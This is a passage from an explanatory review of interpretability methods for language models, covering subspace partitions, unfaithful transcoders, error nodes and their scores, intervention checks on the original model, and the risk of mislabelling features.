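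The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. However, their results use the best settings they found on these same tests. For the giver's name, their subspaces scored only 0.50 before adjusting for size or variance, while the clusters of features scored 0.74.

They also examined subspaces by collecting inputs with similar activations, a simpler version of the preimages in the counting and addition models. For one occurrence of "a", four subspaces after the same layer represented the current token, the previous word ("under"), the approximate position, and the topic (licences and permission).

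A test on larger models used prompts that first state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask for the field. Qwen2.5-1.5B can then either copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from stored knowledge. One 256-dimensional subspace in this model affected only the recall, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the copying.

The partition is still coarse, since the merging started from subspaces with at least 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller spaces. They could not interpret some of the small subspaces they found. They also assume meaningful subspaces lie at right angles to each other.

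They propose connecting subspaces through the model's weights to make circuits that hold for every prompt, but they do not build such circuits. Even if they did, an edge from a subspace for the previous token would not show whether a head reads the whole token or only whether that token is a preposition.

### Graphs that depend on the dictionary

A transcoder can reproduce a block's output by a method that the block does not use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a model that computes the absolute value of each input separately. The transcoder learned the right mechanism on random data. When one data point made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder also learned a feature that recognises that data point and produces the model's output for it, although the model does not treat it specially. The extra feature lets the transcoder handle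 that data point with fewer active features.

Olah removed it by also training the transcoder to match the block's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. He calls these results preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a two-layer network built by hand to compute $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. The trained transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.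 The real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

The transcoder's training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes activating another feature much more than letting an active one write to another layer. Gemma-2 2B shows signs of the same tendency. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders for each layer, the contribution grew steadily with depth. Nobody knows the true circuit there, so this does not prove that the cross-layer version is wrong, but a researcher's account of where the model condenses information would depend on which type of transcoder they used.

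The size of the dictionary also matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries tended to have less general features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. If three features merge into one in a graph, the model may have combined them into a more general concept, or the dictionary may have split one of the model's features into three. The three features for "digital" could be an example of either.

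### What error nodes leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues report a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show where the refusal comes from.

Two scores measure how serious the problem is. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. For one prompt on the 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

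*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how the more lenient completeness score can hide a failure. The experiment changed one fact in a model's weights but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the experiment did not change. The error nodes probably took over what the transcoder could no longer represent. The local replacement model would still match the output exactly.

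### Interventions on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute, so researchers need to test it on the original model. They change the strength of a transcoder feature, insert the resulting vector into the original and observe the effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because predictions from a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to fail. In its example, a "Texas" feature becomes active before the model answers "Austin", and manipulating features makes the original model answer "Sacramento".

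However, some predictions can hardly fail. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, and the experiment holds attention fixed, inserting less of A's vector almost automatically lowers B, because the edge weight and the intervention both measure how strongly that vector affects B. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the real test is whether changing A has the predicted effect on a later feature C that depends on B.

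Every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts was removed, one at a time. The influence that the graph predicted for a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs rank influences roughly correctly, but it does not show that they predict the sizes of those influences.

In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and the substitute and compared the resulting changes in the activations. One layer later, these pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range with the largest effect.

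*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The test removed single features from the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The results were comparable to those of Ameisen and colleagues, though the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies rather than an independent sample.

### Labels and what the receiver uses

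An edge weight can correctly measure how strongly one feature drives another even if people have labeled a feature wrongly. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it represented a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. In ordinary text, a number ending in 5 often follows such pairs, so the examples fit both labels. The labels differ in whether the model has already merged the two final digits into a sum.

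A correct label can also be more specific than what the later features use. Each of the three "digital" features responds to a particular form of the word, but the acronym depends only on the word's first letter. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by judging their roles on the prompt, and no automatic method they tried could replace this judgement. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, but its grouping ignores the connections between them. It could therefore group features with similar meanings but different effects on later features.

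Ameisen and colleagues could check a label for two-digit addition by plotting how strongly the feature activated on all 10,000 sums. Nobody can list all the inputs for features about harmful requests, and the researchers expect labelling mistakes there to be worse.
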